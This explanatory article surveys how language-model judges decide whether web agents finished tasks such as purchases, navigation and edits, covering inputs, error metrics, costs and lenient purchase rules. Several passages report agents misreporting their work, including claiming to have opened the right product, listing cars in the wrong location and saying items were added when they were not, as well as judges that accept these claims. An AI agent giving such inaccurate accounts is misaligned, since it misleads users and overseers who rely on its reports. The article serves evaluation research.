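# Judging with a language model whether a web agent completed its task: success criteria for purchases, information, navigation and edits

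## What the judge decides, and the four types of task

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser on a person's behalf. The person gives it a task in ordinary words. At each step, the agent takes the current page as input, either as a screenshot or as text, chooses an action such as clicking a link or typing in a box, and receives the resulting page. When it stops, it usually returns a short text to the user, called the final answer. The pages, actions and final answer make up the trajectory, the full record of one attempt.

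Developers need to know which attempts succeeded, often for thousands of attempts. They use this information to compute benchmark scores, select good attempts as training data for new agents, and let an agent try again after a failure. Having people read the trajectories is slow and costs money, so a second language model, called the judge, often reads them instead. Papers also call it a verifier or an evaluator.

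### One attempt and its verdict

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example task "Tell me the cost of my latest canceled order." A competent agent opens the user's profile page, goes to the list of past orders, finds the most recent cancelled one and returns its total. An agent that picks the wrong order still returns a price, so the answer alone doesn't reveal the mistake. In one attempt the paper examines, the price did not come from a cancelled order. A judge built on the open-weight model Mixtral missed this on a cluttered page, while OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4V judged the attempt correctly.

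The judge's job can be written as a function. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write g for the user's goal and τ for the trajectory, where

τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T).

Each s is a screenshot and each a is an action. The judge is a function V that takes g and τ and returns a verdict, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can also return more, such as a score for how well the agent acted or a diagnosis of where it went wrong. Other papers use different letters for much the same thing. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) defines a judge that takes a task description, a list of actions and a list of screenshots, and deliberately leaves out the final answer.

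The judge decides only from the task and the record, because the function has no argument for a reference answer or for the contents of the site's database.

The judge's verdict can also differ from the truth. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses y for whether the agent really solved the task and ŷ for the judge's verdict. Its agent learns only from ŷ. On a live website, people are usually the best available source for y, and Rosset and colleagues phrase the question as "would a reasonable user consider the task done?"

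### Scripted checks in sandboxes and on live sites

The older way to score an attempt is to write a short program for each task that tests for the right result. This works well in a sandbox, a copy of a website that the researchers host themselves. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known sandbox, with 812 tasks across a shop, a discussion forum, a site for collaborative software development and a content management system for an online store. The researchers can reset every site to the same starting state before a run. Because they own the data, they know the right answers and can inspect the sites' underlying data as well as their pages.

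For a task that asks for information, the WebArena script compares the final answer with a stored one. If the task asks which customer has the most cancellations, the answer must match "Samantha Jones" exactly. If it asks for a customer's name and email address, the answer passes if both strings appear anywhere in it. Travel times can be written in too many ways for either method ("2h58min", "2:58"), so GPT-4 compares those answers with the stored ones. WebArena therefore used a language model in its scoring from the start, but only to compare two phrases.

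For the other tasks, the script inspects the site. One task is to post a question about whether the user needs a car in New York City. The script finds the newest post and checks that its address belongs to the "nyc" forum and that its text contains "a car in NYC". The steps the agent took don't affect the result. Depending on the task, a script may also query the site's database or read the address of the final page.

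Checks like these have advantages over a judge because, as *TimeWarp* (2026) notes, they are cheap, give exactly the same result each time, and don't depend on an outside model. That benchmark uses scripts to check 229 of its 231 goals and keeps a judge as a fallback for subjective tasks.

Scripted checks still make mistakes, usually by being too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025) found that the scripts of common benchmarks tend to underreport success. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had recorded as failures. On WebArena, 5 of 23 had actually succeeded, including one in which the agent correctly listed the five posts the user wanted. On WorkArena, whose scripts read the records and fields of a business database, the review found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. The samples are small, but the contrast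 suggests that the errors come more from matching text than from scripting itself. Because the review covered only recorded failures, it cannot show how often scripts pass a bad attempt. *Environment Maps* (2026) reports that checks in WebArena's original style passed some tasks despite formatting errors and invented content.

Researchers have tried both repairing the scripts and replacing them. *WebArena Verified* re-audited all 812 tasks, dropped loose substring matching, and added checks of the site's stored data for tasks that change something. This cut false negatives by about 11% on the one agent tested. Some of its new checks can still miss a success because they rely on a particular request from the browser. When the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) creates a requested forum post through the site's programming interface, it sends no such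 request and fails the check, even though the post is on the forum. *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges.

Live websites mostly lack the conditions that make scripts workable, partly because their pages change. Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebCanvas* (2024) describes an attempt to script live sites anyway, by marking "key nodes" for each task, such as an address or page element that any good attempt has to pass through. Of 780 tasks, 96 had already expired, and its developers discarded another 142 because the task was ambiguous or the key nodes were hard to define. Question sets also go out of date, and *Web$hell* (2026) reports having to drop questions whose source pages had vanished or no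 longer held the evidence for the stored answer.

A live site also offers many legitimate ways to reach a goal, including some that nobody thought of when writing the check, and outsiders can't query its database. On WebArena, the script can look up whether an order exists after a purchase, but an outside evaluator of a purchase from a real shop has only the pages that the shop showed the agent.

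A judge avoids much of this because it reads the pages as they were during the attempt. If a price changed last week, the screenshot shows the new price. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) relies on a judge partly for this reason, since the right answers to many of its tasks change over time. However, the judge's verdict is also a model output and can be wrong.

### From three types of task to four

A judge without a script still needs a rule for what counts as done, and no single rule fits every task. If the user asked for a comment to be deleted and it is still there, the agent has failed, however good its written answer is. The common solution is to sort tasks into types and give each type its own criterion.

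People sorted web tasks into types before web agents existed. *Relating Web pages to enable information-gathering tasks* (2008) describes how the computer scientist Andrei Broder divided them into navigational, informational and transactional tasks. Zhou and colleagues also used three categories in WebArena, but different ones: information seeking, site navigation, and "content and configuration". The last included editing a README file, changing privacy settings and buying things online.

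Pan and colleagues used this scheme in a judge's instructions in April 2024. Their prompt tells the model that it is an expert evaluator of web navigation agents and describes three types of task: information seeking, site navigation and content modification. It then asks for the model's reasoning on one line and the word "success" or "failure" on another. The description no longer includes purchases. A judge would presumably treat an order as a change to the site's content, which is workable in WebArena because the agent can place the order without anyone being charged.

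Requiring a completed order is less workable on live shops. *Explorer* (Pahuja, Lu and colleagues, February 2025) used agents to produce training data on real websites at scale. One task was to purchase a three-seat UPPLAND sofa from IKEA. The agents had instructions to stop at any login prompt or request for payment, so that no real transaction could take place. A judge that demanded a completed order would therefore have failed every attempt at a purchase. Pahuja and colleagues adopted the earlier prompt and added transactions as a fourth type of task, with a criterion that an agent can meet without paying. The judge then passed about 94,000 of 175,000 trajectories, at roughly 2.4 cents each.

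The four types and their criteria, as the *Explorer* prompt has them, are these:

| Type of task | Example | Criterion for success |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Buy the UPPLAND sofa from IKEA | The agent has at least put the product in the cart or begun the checkout. |
| Information seeking | Give the cost of the latest cancelled order | The final answer contains the information, or states that it is not available. |
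| Site navigation | Open the merge requests assigned to me | The actions and the final page show that the agent reached the page the user wanted. |
| Content modification | Delete the reviews by a certain user | The actions and the final page show that the agent made the change. |

The task type determines which part of the trajectory counts. The judge must read the final answer for information seeking, but the prompt tells it to disregard that answer for site navigation and content modification. The judge must also infer the type, because the template of Pan and colleagues has slots for the user's request, the actions, the last page and the agent's response, but none for the type. WebArena Verified, which uses scripted checks, sorts its tasks into RETRIEVE, MUTATE and NAVIGATE, categories close to the original three. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation, the agent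 itself must declare which kind of operation it performed and with what status, and the script then checks this declaration.

Researchers kept using the three-type prompt after the fourth type was introduced. *ReasoningBank* (September 2025), which describes a memory system for agents, used the older version. Li and colleagues used it in 2026 for *SkillAny* and the three rival methods they compared it with. Their wording is so close to the original that it keeps a stray quotation mark in the format instructions. They worked in WebArena, where the lack of a transaction type does less harm. On a live shopping site, the same prompt would give the judge no stated rule for purchases.

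### Measuring a judge's errors

A judge can pass an attempt that failed or fail one that succeeded, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish the two errors. For example, if an agent makes 100 attempts and 40 succeed, a judge might pass 34 of the successes and 18 of the 60 failures.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 18 | 42 | 60 |
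| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right: (34 + 42) / 100 = 0.76.

The false positive rate is the share of truly failed attempts that the judge passes: 18 / 60 = 0.30.

The false negative rate is the share of truly successful attempts that the judge marks as failed, here 6 / 40 = 0.15. Some papers instead report recall, which is one minus the false negative rate, or 0.85.

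Precision is the share of passed attempts that truly succeeded, here 34 / 52 = 0.65, so about 35% of the passed attempts were failures. Precision is easy to confuse with the false positive rate, which is the share of all failed attempts that the judge passed, here 30%.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck. A judge that failed every attempt would be right 60 times out of 100 in this example without reading anything. To find the agreement that chance alone would produce, keep the totals in the table and suppose that verdict and truth have nothing to do with each other. Both would then come out as success in 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.208 of attempts and both as failure in 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.288, which adds up to 0.496. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could be:

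(0.76 − 0.496) / (1 − 0.496) = 0.264 / 0.504 = 0.52.

A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that fails everything scores 0 despite its accuracy of 0.60.

Someone who saw only the verdicts would report a success rate of 52% for an agent whose true rate is 40%. The gap depends on the agent as well as on the judge. If the same judge, with the same two error rates, evaluates a weak agent that succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts, it will pass an average of 8.5 of the successes and 27 of the 90 failures. The reported success rate is then 35.5%, and precision falls to 0.24. Precision measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to the judge's precision on another agent with a very different success rate.

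Whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on how the verdict is used. For training data, it is mostly false positives, since about a third of the attempts a developer kept in the first example would be failures. Pan and colleagues saw the reverse in a preliminary study of agents that retry after a negative verdict. A false positive only deprived the agent of another try, while a false negative made it redo a task it had already finished, and the second attempt nearly always failed.

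## Choosing what the judge sees

In the formal definition, the judge takes the whole trajectory, but real judges usually receive only part of it. This is because a long attempt can produce more than a hundred screenshots, which are hard for the model to process and raise the cost, and because some parts of the record are more trustworthy than others. The developer can choose from the screenshots, the list of actions, the text of the pages, the agent's final answer and, for some agents, the reasoning the agent writes before each action.

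The judge often receives a page's text as an accessibility tree, the structured description of page elements that browsers prepare for screen readers. The tree names each button, link and heading, and can record whether a checkbox is ticked. It can also include content outside the visible part of the page, which an ordinary screenshot cuts off.

### The evidence each type of task needs

For information seeking, the judge needs the final answer, because that is all the user gets. An annotator working for Rosset and colleagues described an attempt at a task about maps of Brooklyn neighbourhoods. The agent reached the right page of the transit authority's site and extracted the names of the maps, but its final answer never listed them. A judge that receives only screenshots and actions could easily pass this attempt. The judge also needs the pages to check whether the answer is true.

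For site navigation, the last page matters most, but the settings that produced it matter too. Xue and colleagues asked agents to browse used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012 on a car-pricing site, sorted by highest price. OpenAI's Operator set the year filter to 2001 to 2012. The resulting page still lists Mercedes cars, many possibly from the right years, so the judge needs a screenshot that shows the filter.

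Text written by the agent is a poor substitute for that screenshot. In a case from Lù and Kazemnejad, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and a judge without screenshots accepted the claim.

For content modification tasks, the judge should see both the agent's actions and their result. Some agents fill in a form but never submit it, which a screenshot of the completed form would not reveal. The action history shows whether the agent clicked submit, and the next page shows whether the site accepted the change.

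The cart or checkout page shows what the agent selected, but often not why. If the user asked for a product that a certain magazine recommends, the recommendation is on a page the agent visited much earlier. A judge with only the last screenshot can see which product is in the cart, but it can't check that the magazine recommends it.

Four designs show how developers have dealt with these needs:

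| Judge | Screenshots | Action history | Page text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 by default if there are too many | No | No | Yes |
| Explorer's judge | Those of the trajectory | Yes | Last page | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those with a relevance score of at least 3 out of 5 | Yes | No | No |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant few for each criterion | Yes | No | Yes |

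### WebVoyager's judge: screenshots and the final answer

WebVoyager (2024) is a web agent with its own benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. Its judge, originally built on GPT-4V, takes the screenshots and the agent's final answer and returns success or failure. These inputs suit information-seeking tasks because the judge can compare the answer with the pages. But the judge doesn't get the action history, so it has to infer from the screenshots what the agent clicked.

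Length is a bigger problem, because Operator's attempts often exceed 100 screenshots. If the judge receives all of them, it has to find the few that matter. If it receives only the last 30, it may miss the page where the agent chose a product or set a filter.

Xue and colleagues checked how agreement with human verdicts changed with the number of steps in Operator's attempts. Agreement fell markedly for WebVoyager's judge. It also fell for the judge of Pan and colleagues, which has the opposite problem because it receives only the last screenshot. The choice of inputs probably explains part of the decline, since WebJudge, which selects screenshots, held up relatively well on the same attempts even at 80 steps. Longer attempts may also be harder to judge, because agents tend to take more steps when they fail.

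### Explorer's judge: actions and the text of the last page

The judge in *Explorer* receives the action history as well as the screenshots and the agent's response. Pahuja and colleagues also give it the last page in markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings and links, because the browser window may not show the whole page. The judge can then find details below the visible part, such as a confirmation message or a total price.

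The text covers only the last page, so the judge still can't see anything that was out of view on earlier pages. How much this matters depends on how the agent records screenshots. Of the agents that Xue and colleagues tested, SeeAct and Agent-E capture the whole page, while Operator, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use capture only the visible part.

Explorer's judge receives every screenshot, which is workable for this data because successful attempts average only 7.7 steps. The task description is a less usual input. An agent explores a site and refines its task as it goes, and another model then writes the final description from the completed actions and screenshots. The judge therefore checks the attempt against a goal derived from the attempt itself. Some rejected attempts never formed a coherent task, such as those where the agent looked at several products without adding any to the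 cart.

### WebJudge: selected screenshots and no final answer

Xue and colleagues built WebJudge for Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. It works in three steps.

1. A model reads the task description and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that the task states explicitly. The prompt forbids adding unstated ones. For the Mercedes task, the list would include the make, the years 2004 to 2012 and sorting by highest price.
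2. A model examines each screenshot separately. It describes the page, explains whether the page holds evidence that the task requires, and gives a relevance score from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps every screenshot that scores 3 or more.
3. A model receives the task, the key points, the full action history, and the selected screenshots with the reasons for selecting them. It then writes out its reasoning and returns success or failure.

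In the Mercedes attempt, the second step should keep the page with the year filter even if the agent later scrolled past it. The third step can then compare the filter's range, 2001 to 2012, with the requested one. Under WebJudge's instructions, any deviation from a requested range is a failure.

The judge doesn't see the agent's final answer, partly because some agents, such as SeeAct, don't return one, and the developers wanted a judge that would treat all agents alike. They also left out the agent's intermediate reasoning because Operator doesn't provide it.

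The second reason is that final answers often contain false claims. When asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, the agent Browser Use gave a list of cars it said were near Kentwood, but one was in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and another was in Murrieta, California. In another attempt, the agent presented a job as the most recent without having sorted the listings by date. Xue and colleagues found that such answers were a main cause of false positives in WebVoyager's judge. They also argue that a judge that mostly reads screenshots is less likely to favour text written by a language model.

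WebJudge doesn't see the agent's answer, so in information-seeking tasks it can establish that the agent found the right page and that the information was on it, but not that the agent reported it correctly or at all. This may be tolerable in a benchmark that mostly tests how well agents operate websites. For a service whose users ask questions, the evaluation would leave out the answer, which is what they care about.

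The action history can also reintroduce the agent's claims. When Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on the trajectories of AgentRewardBench, they attached the agent's reasoning to each action. That reasoning could state that the agent had applied a filter when it had not, and the claim would reach the judge even though the judge never received the agent's final answer.

Selecting screenshots can mislead the judge when an agent corrects a mistake. Operator once chose blue instead of black while looking for men's blazers, noticed the error and fixed it. Screenshots from before and after the correction are both relevant to the colour requirement, but only the later one shows the final setting. The judge therefore needs to be given the screenshots in order and to give the later state more weight.

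### The Universal Verifier: screenshots for each criterion

WebJudge gives each screenshot a single score for the whole task. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues gives each screenshot a separate score for every criterion in a rubric. A model writes this rubric for the task beforehand, as a list of requirements with points.

One of its example tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and then buy it on Amazon. The rubric has three criteria: identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the critical point, the step after which the agent would commit the user to something binding. The attempt has 14 screenshots, numbered from 0. These are some of their relevance scores, where 10 is the highest in the table:

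| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Find it on Amazon | Advance the purchase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

The last screenshot is the best evidence for the purchase, but the judge needs screenshots 8 and 9 to check the recommendation because the last one doesn't show it. The high scores in the table run diagonally from upper left to lower right because most agents work through a task in order.

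For each criterion, the verifier keeps the highest-scoring screenshots up to a fixed limit, which is five in the paper's cost example. Ties go to the later screenshot because it is more likely to show the current state of the page. If a screenshot scores above 7 for a criterion, the verifier can ignore earlier ones that score below 5. A model then extracts evidence for the criterion from each selected screenshot. This keeps the number of images per criterion small even in a long attempt, and the verifier doesn't drop an early screenshot merely because many others came after it.

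Unlike WebJudge, the Universal Verifier keeps the final answer and treats it as a claim to check. It first scores the attempt from the agent's text and actions alone, then scores it again with the screenshots. If the two disagree, the screenshots take precedence. The first pass is separate because a model that already has the screenshots may use them to supply support that the agent never gave. In the face-wash attempt, the agent lost a point because comparing its text with the screenshots showed that it had written "Caron" for the brand "Cardon".

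Rosset and colleagues credit the Universal Verifier's better agreement with people largely to this handling of screenshots, but their experiments don't isolate its effect. The verifier also differs from the older judges in its rubric and extra checks, and the paper attributes roughly half of the improvement during development to better rubrics. Selecting screenshots by criterion plausibly helps, but nobody has yet shown how much it adds over WebJudge's simpler selection with everything else held equal.

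### Screenshots or accessibility trees

AgentRewardBench compares inputs more directly. Lù and Kazemnejad gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's actions and reasoning, and varied only whether it also received the last page as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, both or neither. Experts had labelled the trajectories, which came from five benchmarks.

| Form of the last page | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
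| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The screenshot gave slightly better precision and the tree better recall. Supplying both gave lower precision than the screenshot alone, which the paper attributes to the additional information distracting the judge.

That explanation rests on a difference of 2.4 points with one small model. The larger GPT-4o had higher precision with the tree (69.8% against 68.1%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL had slightly higher precision with the screenshot. Recall was more consistent, as all four models recognised more successes with the tree, by 2.8 to 7.8 points. Even on VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on images, GPT-4o had higher precision with the tree (63.0% against 60.7%), though Claude had higher precision with the screenshot.

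Perhaps the most surprising result is in the last row, where a judge that never received the final page in any form had precision less than four points below the best alternative. These judges apparently based much of their verdicts on the agent's own account of its actions, whether or not they could check it.

Practical limits may determine what the judge sees. Xue and colleagues use screenshots alone because some agents, including Operator, don't supply accessibility trees and some websites don't support them. Trees also lengthen the input, which makes each verdict slower and more expensive.

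### VeriCUA: a judge that searches for evidence

The designs described so far fix in advance either the judge's inputs or the procedure for selecting them. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a judge that chooses what to inspect next based on what it has already found. It first looks over the record and lists the requirements, then uses tools to search for evidence on each one. On a recorded web attempt, it can search the action log, open a particular screenshot, enlarge part of it, extract its text, or search the accessibility tree of a given step.

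By default, the judge makes up to three such passes through a recording. In each pass, it looks first for evidence that the agent met the requirements and then for evidence that the agent didn't. The system labels each piece of evidence by its source. A screenshot taken after an action can confirm the result of that action. The judge can use the agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but not to establish that a requirement was met.

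The judge marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The attempt succeeds if the agent met all the mandatory requirements and fails if it missed any of them. If none is unmet but some are unknown, the attempt is unresolved. The judge abstains on unresolved attempts in a live environment, where it can still inspect the machine after the agent has stopped. Sun and colleagues tested this on Android phones, desktop computers and scientific software, and the judge reached a verdict on 70% to 82% of attempts.

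When the search of a recording doesn't produce a verdict, the judge falls back on a simpler judgment made before the search, based on the last five screenshots and the log of thoughts and actions. This happened in 23% of the WebArena recordings. A developer who wants the judge to abstain on recordings too could drop the fallback and send those attempts to a person.

The judge can settle more cases when it sees accessibility trees as well as screenshots. In one comparison on WebArena, it could resolve only 33% of attempts from screenshots, and the fallback decided the rest. Adding accessibility trees raised the share it resolved to 75%, but overall accuracy stayed at 80.0%. With trees alone, it resolved 85%, but accuracy fell to 76.7%. In one attempt, the last screenshot showed inexpensive shoes, as the user wanted, but the tree showed that the agent was on a keyword search page instead of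 the category page and that some prices were above the limit.

Access to stored data helped even more. On the Android tasks, letting the judge read files and databases as well as the screen raised the share of attempts with a verdict from 45% to 82%, while false positives stayed at 3 out of 41 failed attempts. An outside evaluator of a live website normally has no such access, so a web judge of this kind depends on how much the recording captured. Saving the accessibility tree at every step is one way to capture more with little overhead.

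### What a verdict costs

In *Explorer*, producing and checking one attempt costs roughly 15 cents, including 2.4 cents for the verdict. Pahuja and colleagues price each image at 0.28 cents. If the judge receives one screenshot per step, the 7.7 screenshots of an average attempt cost about 2.2 cents, or about 90% of the cost of the verdict. An attempt with 100 screenshots would cost 28 cents in images alone.

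WebJudge makes one model call per screenshot, plus one to list the key points and one for the verdict, so an attempt with 47 screenshots takes 49 calls. To reduce calls to a large commercial model, Xue and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, WebJudge-7B, to score the screenshots. WebJudge then calls the large model only twice, however long the attempt is, but the small model still has to process every screenshot.

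For the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues give the example of an attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, which takes 65 calls:

| Step | Calls |
|---|---:|
| Writing and checking the rubric, and scoring from the actions alone | 3 |
| Scoring the relevance of each screenshot | 47 |
| Extracting evidence from the 10 selected screenshots | 10 |
| Resolving conditions, correcting assumptions, rescoring, finding side effects and deciding the outcome | 5 |

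Most of these calls can run at the same time, so the delay is much shorter than if they ran one after another. A smaller model can also do the relevance scoring, which accounts for 47 of the 65 calls. For a majority vote, developers can repeat only the last three steps, so three votes would bring the total to 71 calls.

The search in VeriCUA takes even more computation. Sun and colleagues report that it uses 150,000 to 208,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per WebArena recording, compared with 43,000 to 61,000 for three simpler judges combined when those judges read accessibility trees. They recommend their judge for filtering training data and assigning rewards, but not for interactive use, where someone is waiting for the verdict.

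## Purchases and bookings: counting a cart or checkout page as success

Even with the right evidence, a judge needs a rule for when a purchase is complete. The obvious rule is that the shop must have accepted the order, but on a live website this means somebody has to pay. Explorer's judge accepts an unfinished purchase.

### The pending-purchase rule

Pahuja and colleagues' judge prompt requires the agent to at least start adding the product to the cart or checking out. If the agent does this and then reaches a login page, the attempt still counts as a success. An attempt also succeeds if the product is in the cart and only the purchase is pending, or if a checkout page for the product is visible. Together, these instructions make up the pending-purchase rule.

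One of Explorer's attempts is an example of this rule. The agent started with the vague task of finding the day's deals on Amazon and clicked on the deals link. It then narrowed the task to buying an item with at least 30% off, opened the page of an eero Wi-Fi router that was 36% off, and clicked "Buy Now". A model summarised the attempt as a task to buy the router on Amazon, and the judge ruled it a success because the agent had started the checkout. The judge also wrote that the agent had put the router in the cart, but none of the three actions shown does that, and "Buy Now" normally skips the cart. The mistake didn't affect the verdict, because starting the checkout was enough.

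One of the judges that Pan and colleagues built earlier rates single steps on an iPhone. In one example in its prompt, the goal is to buy the latest iPhone on Amazon. The agent starts on the checkout page and taps once, and the example counts the goal as reached only when the screen shows a successful purchase. Explorer's judge would have passed the agent on the checkout page, before the tap.

### Why Explorer's agents stop before paying

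Explorer uses GPT-4o in four roles to produce its training data. A proposer suggests a task and takes the first action, a refiner chooses the later actions and adjusts the task, a summariser writes the final description, and the judge gives the verdict.

The proposer and refiner must stop at login pages, CAPTCHAs and requests for payment, which Pahuja and colleagues present as an ethical safeguard. But the summariser is instructed to write descriptions with verbs such as "buy" and "book", ideally involving a transaction or information about a specific product. The pipeline therefore produces tasks that call for a purchase the agents aren't allowed to make. If the judge required an order confirmation, the training data would contain hardly any shopping beyond searching and browsing.

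The scale of the project also ruled out real orders. The agents ran for about 50 hours in 60 parallel processes. If even 1% of their 175,000 attempts had ended in an order, the researchers would have had 1,750 purchases to pay for or cancel.

The paper estimates that the judge accepted 53.1% of the attempts. At about 15 cents per attempt, each accepted one costs 15 / 0.531, or about 28 cents. A stricter rule for purchases would have removed most of the shopping examples and raised the cost per accepted attempt.

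Developers can avoid the problem by wording the task differently. Many of the Android tasks that Pan and colleagues used end at the cart or the checkout, such as "Add razer nari to the cart on target, then select checkout." The judge needs no special leniency for such a task, since the user asked the agent to go only that far. *WebMall* (2025), which uses simulated shops, has one category of tasks that end when the agent has added the right offers to the cart, and another that requires it to go through the checkout and fill in the shipping and billing forms. The benchmark can test those forms safely because the shops don't ship anything.

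### The rule applied to one purchase

Take Explorer's task of buying the UPPLAND sofa, and suppose that the user also asked for a particular colour, which the original task doesn't mention. The attempt could end in several ways:

| State at the end | Verdict under the rule | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The right sofa is in the cart | Success | Nothing |
| The sofa is in the cart in the wrong colour | Unclear | Whether the colour is part of "the product" |
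| Two of the right sofa are in the cart | Success, read literally | Whether the quantity matters |
| The agent clicked "Add to cart", but an error left the cart empty | Unclear | Whether a click without effect counts as starting |
| A login page appeared before the agent could add anything | Failure | Whether the agent's duty to stop there excuses it |
| The checkout page shows the sofa and an unwanted warranty | Success, read literally | Whether extras matter |

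A careful judge should fail a sofa of the wrong colour, because the prompt as a whole is about whether the agent did what the user wanted. But a judge that relies on the line about pending purchases could pass the task because a sofa is in the cart, without checking the colour. In Explorer's data, the agent may not have caused the mismatch, because the summariser sometimes adds requirements that the agent never tried to meet. Pahuja and colleagues examined trajectories that people had marked as failures and found that these added requirements were one of the two most common causes.

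Parts of the rule conflict when the cart is empty. The agent has arguably met the minimum by starting the add-to-cart process, but there is no product in the cart. Failure is the sensible verdict because the user would have to start again. To reach it, the judge has to look at the page that followed the click, since the list of actions would be the same if the click had worked.

When an agent stops at a login page as instructed, the verdict depends on when the shop requires an account. The agent passes if the shop lets visitors fill a cart and requires an account only at the checkout, but fails if the shop requires one first. This is reasonable for a training set, because the failed attempt contains little worth imitating. In a comparison of agents, it would penalise whichever agent received more tasks on shops that require an account first.

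A user who clicked through without noticing two sofas or a warranty in the cart would pay for them. The transaction rule does not require the judge to check for them.

Bookings are even harder to judge, because the success condition mentions only carts and checkouts, and many booking sites have no cart. A judge could count as the checkout the closest equivalent, which is the page that asks for the traveller's details or payment after the agent has chosen a flight or room. It should then also check the date, times and number of people. Some of Explorer's tasks are worded in a way that avoids this problem. One asks the agent to find a Penske truck rental location in Anaheim and "start the reservation process", so the agent can finish it without reserving anything.

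The stopping instructions also fail to cover some free bookings. A restaurant's site may accept a reservation with only a name and a phone number, so the agent would never reach a login or payment page, where it is told to stop. It could confirm the reservation under an invented name, and the restaurant would hold a table that no one will use.

### Checking what is in the cart

Several of these gaps concern the contents of the cart, which a program can check exactly in a simulated shop. For *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) built a shop with 10,000 products and had a language model play the customer. Each customer has a target list of products and quantities, which is hidden from the shopping agent until the customer reveals it in conversation. A program then reconstructs the final cart from the log of the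 agent's actions and compares it with the target.

Let C[p] be the number of units of product p in the final cart, and q the number the customer wanted. The number of matched units is

m = Σ min(C[p], q),

summed over the products in the target. The study derives four measures from this comparison:

- Cart recall is m divided by the total number of units the customer wanted.
- Cart precision is m divided by the total number of units in the cart.
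- Goal achievement means that the cart holds at least the wanted quantity of every target product.
- Exact-cart success means that the cart holds the target products in the target quantities and nothing else.

For the sofa, counting each colour as a separate product and the warranty as one extra unit, they give these results:

| Final cart | Recall | Precision | Goal achieved | Exact cart |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
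| One sofa in the right colour | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| One sofa in the wrong colour | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Two sofas in the right colour | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| The right sofa and a warranty | 1 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Empty | 0 | Undefined | No | No |

Read literally, the pending-purchase rule tolerates any number of extra items, as goal achievement does. In one shopping session from the study, the customer wanted 15 different products. The agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B, put all of them in the cart, so recall was 1.0 and the goal counted as achieved. But the cart held 28 different products, including nine units of an item the customer wanted only one of. Precision was 0.344, so about two thirds of the units were surplus. A judge that checked only whether the wanted products were in the cart would have passed this attempt.

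The same agent had the highest average recall of the eight in the study, 0.85, and achieved the goal most often, in 66% of trials. Its precision was 0.89, lower than that of five other agents. A developer who chose an agent by the lenient measure would therefore have picked one that tends to overfill carts. Under the exact measure, the eight agents' success rates ranged from 30% to 57%.

The final cart still doesn't show everything that happened. In another session, an agent told the customer that it had added a cap and a beanie when it had not yet tried to add either. In a third, the agent described some liquorice twists as slightly crunchy, although the catalogue called them chewy. The customer chose a different liquorice and the final cart was correct, so checking only the cart would not reveal the false description.

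The larger obstacle on live websites is that exact-cart scoring requires a target cart fixed in advance. Many real requests have several good answers, such as a request for a grey fabric sofa under a certain price. *EgoUseBench* (2026) deals with this by accepting any of several final states for a task. In one of its tasks, the cart must hold the requested tortilla and spread in the right quantities, with no extras. Its script converts equivalent package sizes into the requested units before comparing. It also ignores mistakes that the agent corrected before it stopped, so an agent that first added the wrong spread and then replaced it gets full credit.

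A judge on a live site can do something similar by checking whether the user requested each item in the final cart. *ShopGym* (2026) gives its judge, GPT-5, the history of the cart along with any constraints on its contents. It also fails any attempt in which the agent ran out of steps or time instead of ending the session itself, regardless of the judge's verdict. This rule is meant to catch runs that time out on a page that looks right, for example with the requested product on screen but never in the cart. However, it also fails an agent that has exactly the right cart but runs out of time before declaring itself finished.

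None of this requires a payment. The shopping agents in the study by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde have tools for searching and for adding and removing products, but none for checking out. *EgoUseBench* doesn't require a final submit action either. A developer can therefore check the cart's contents strictly without requiring the agent to place the order.

### Requiring an attempt to pay

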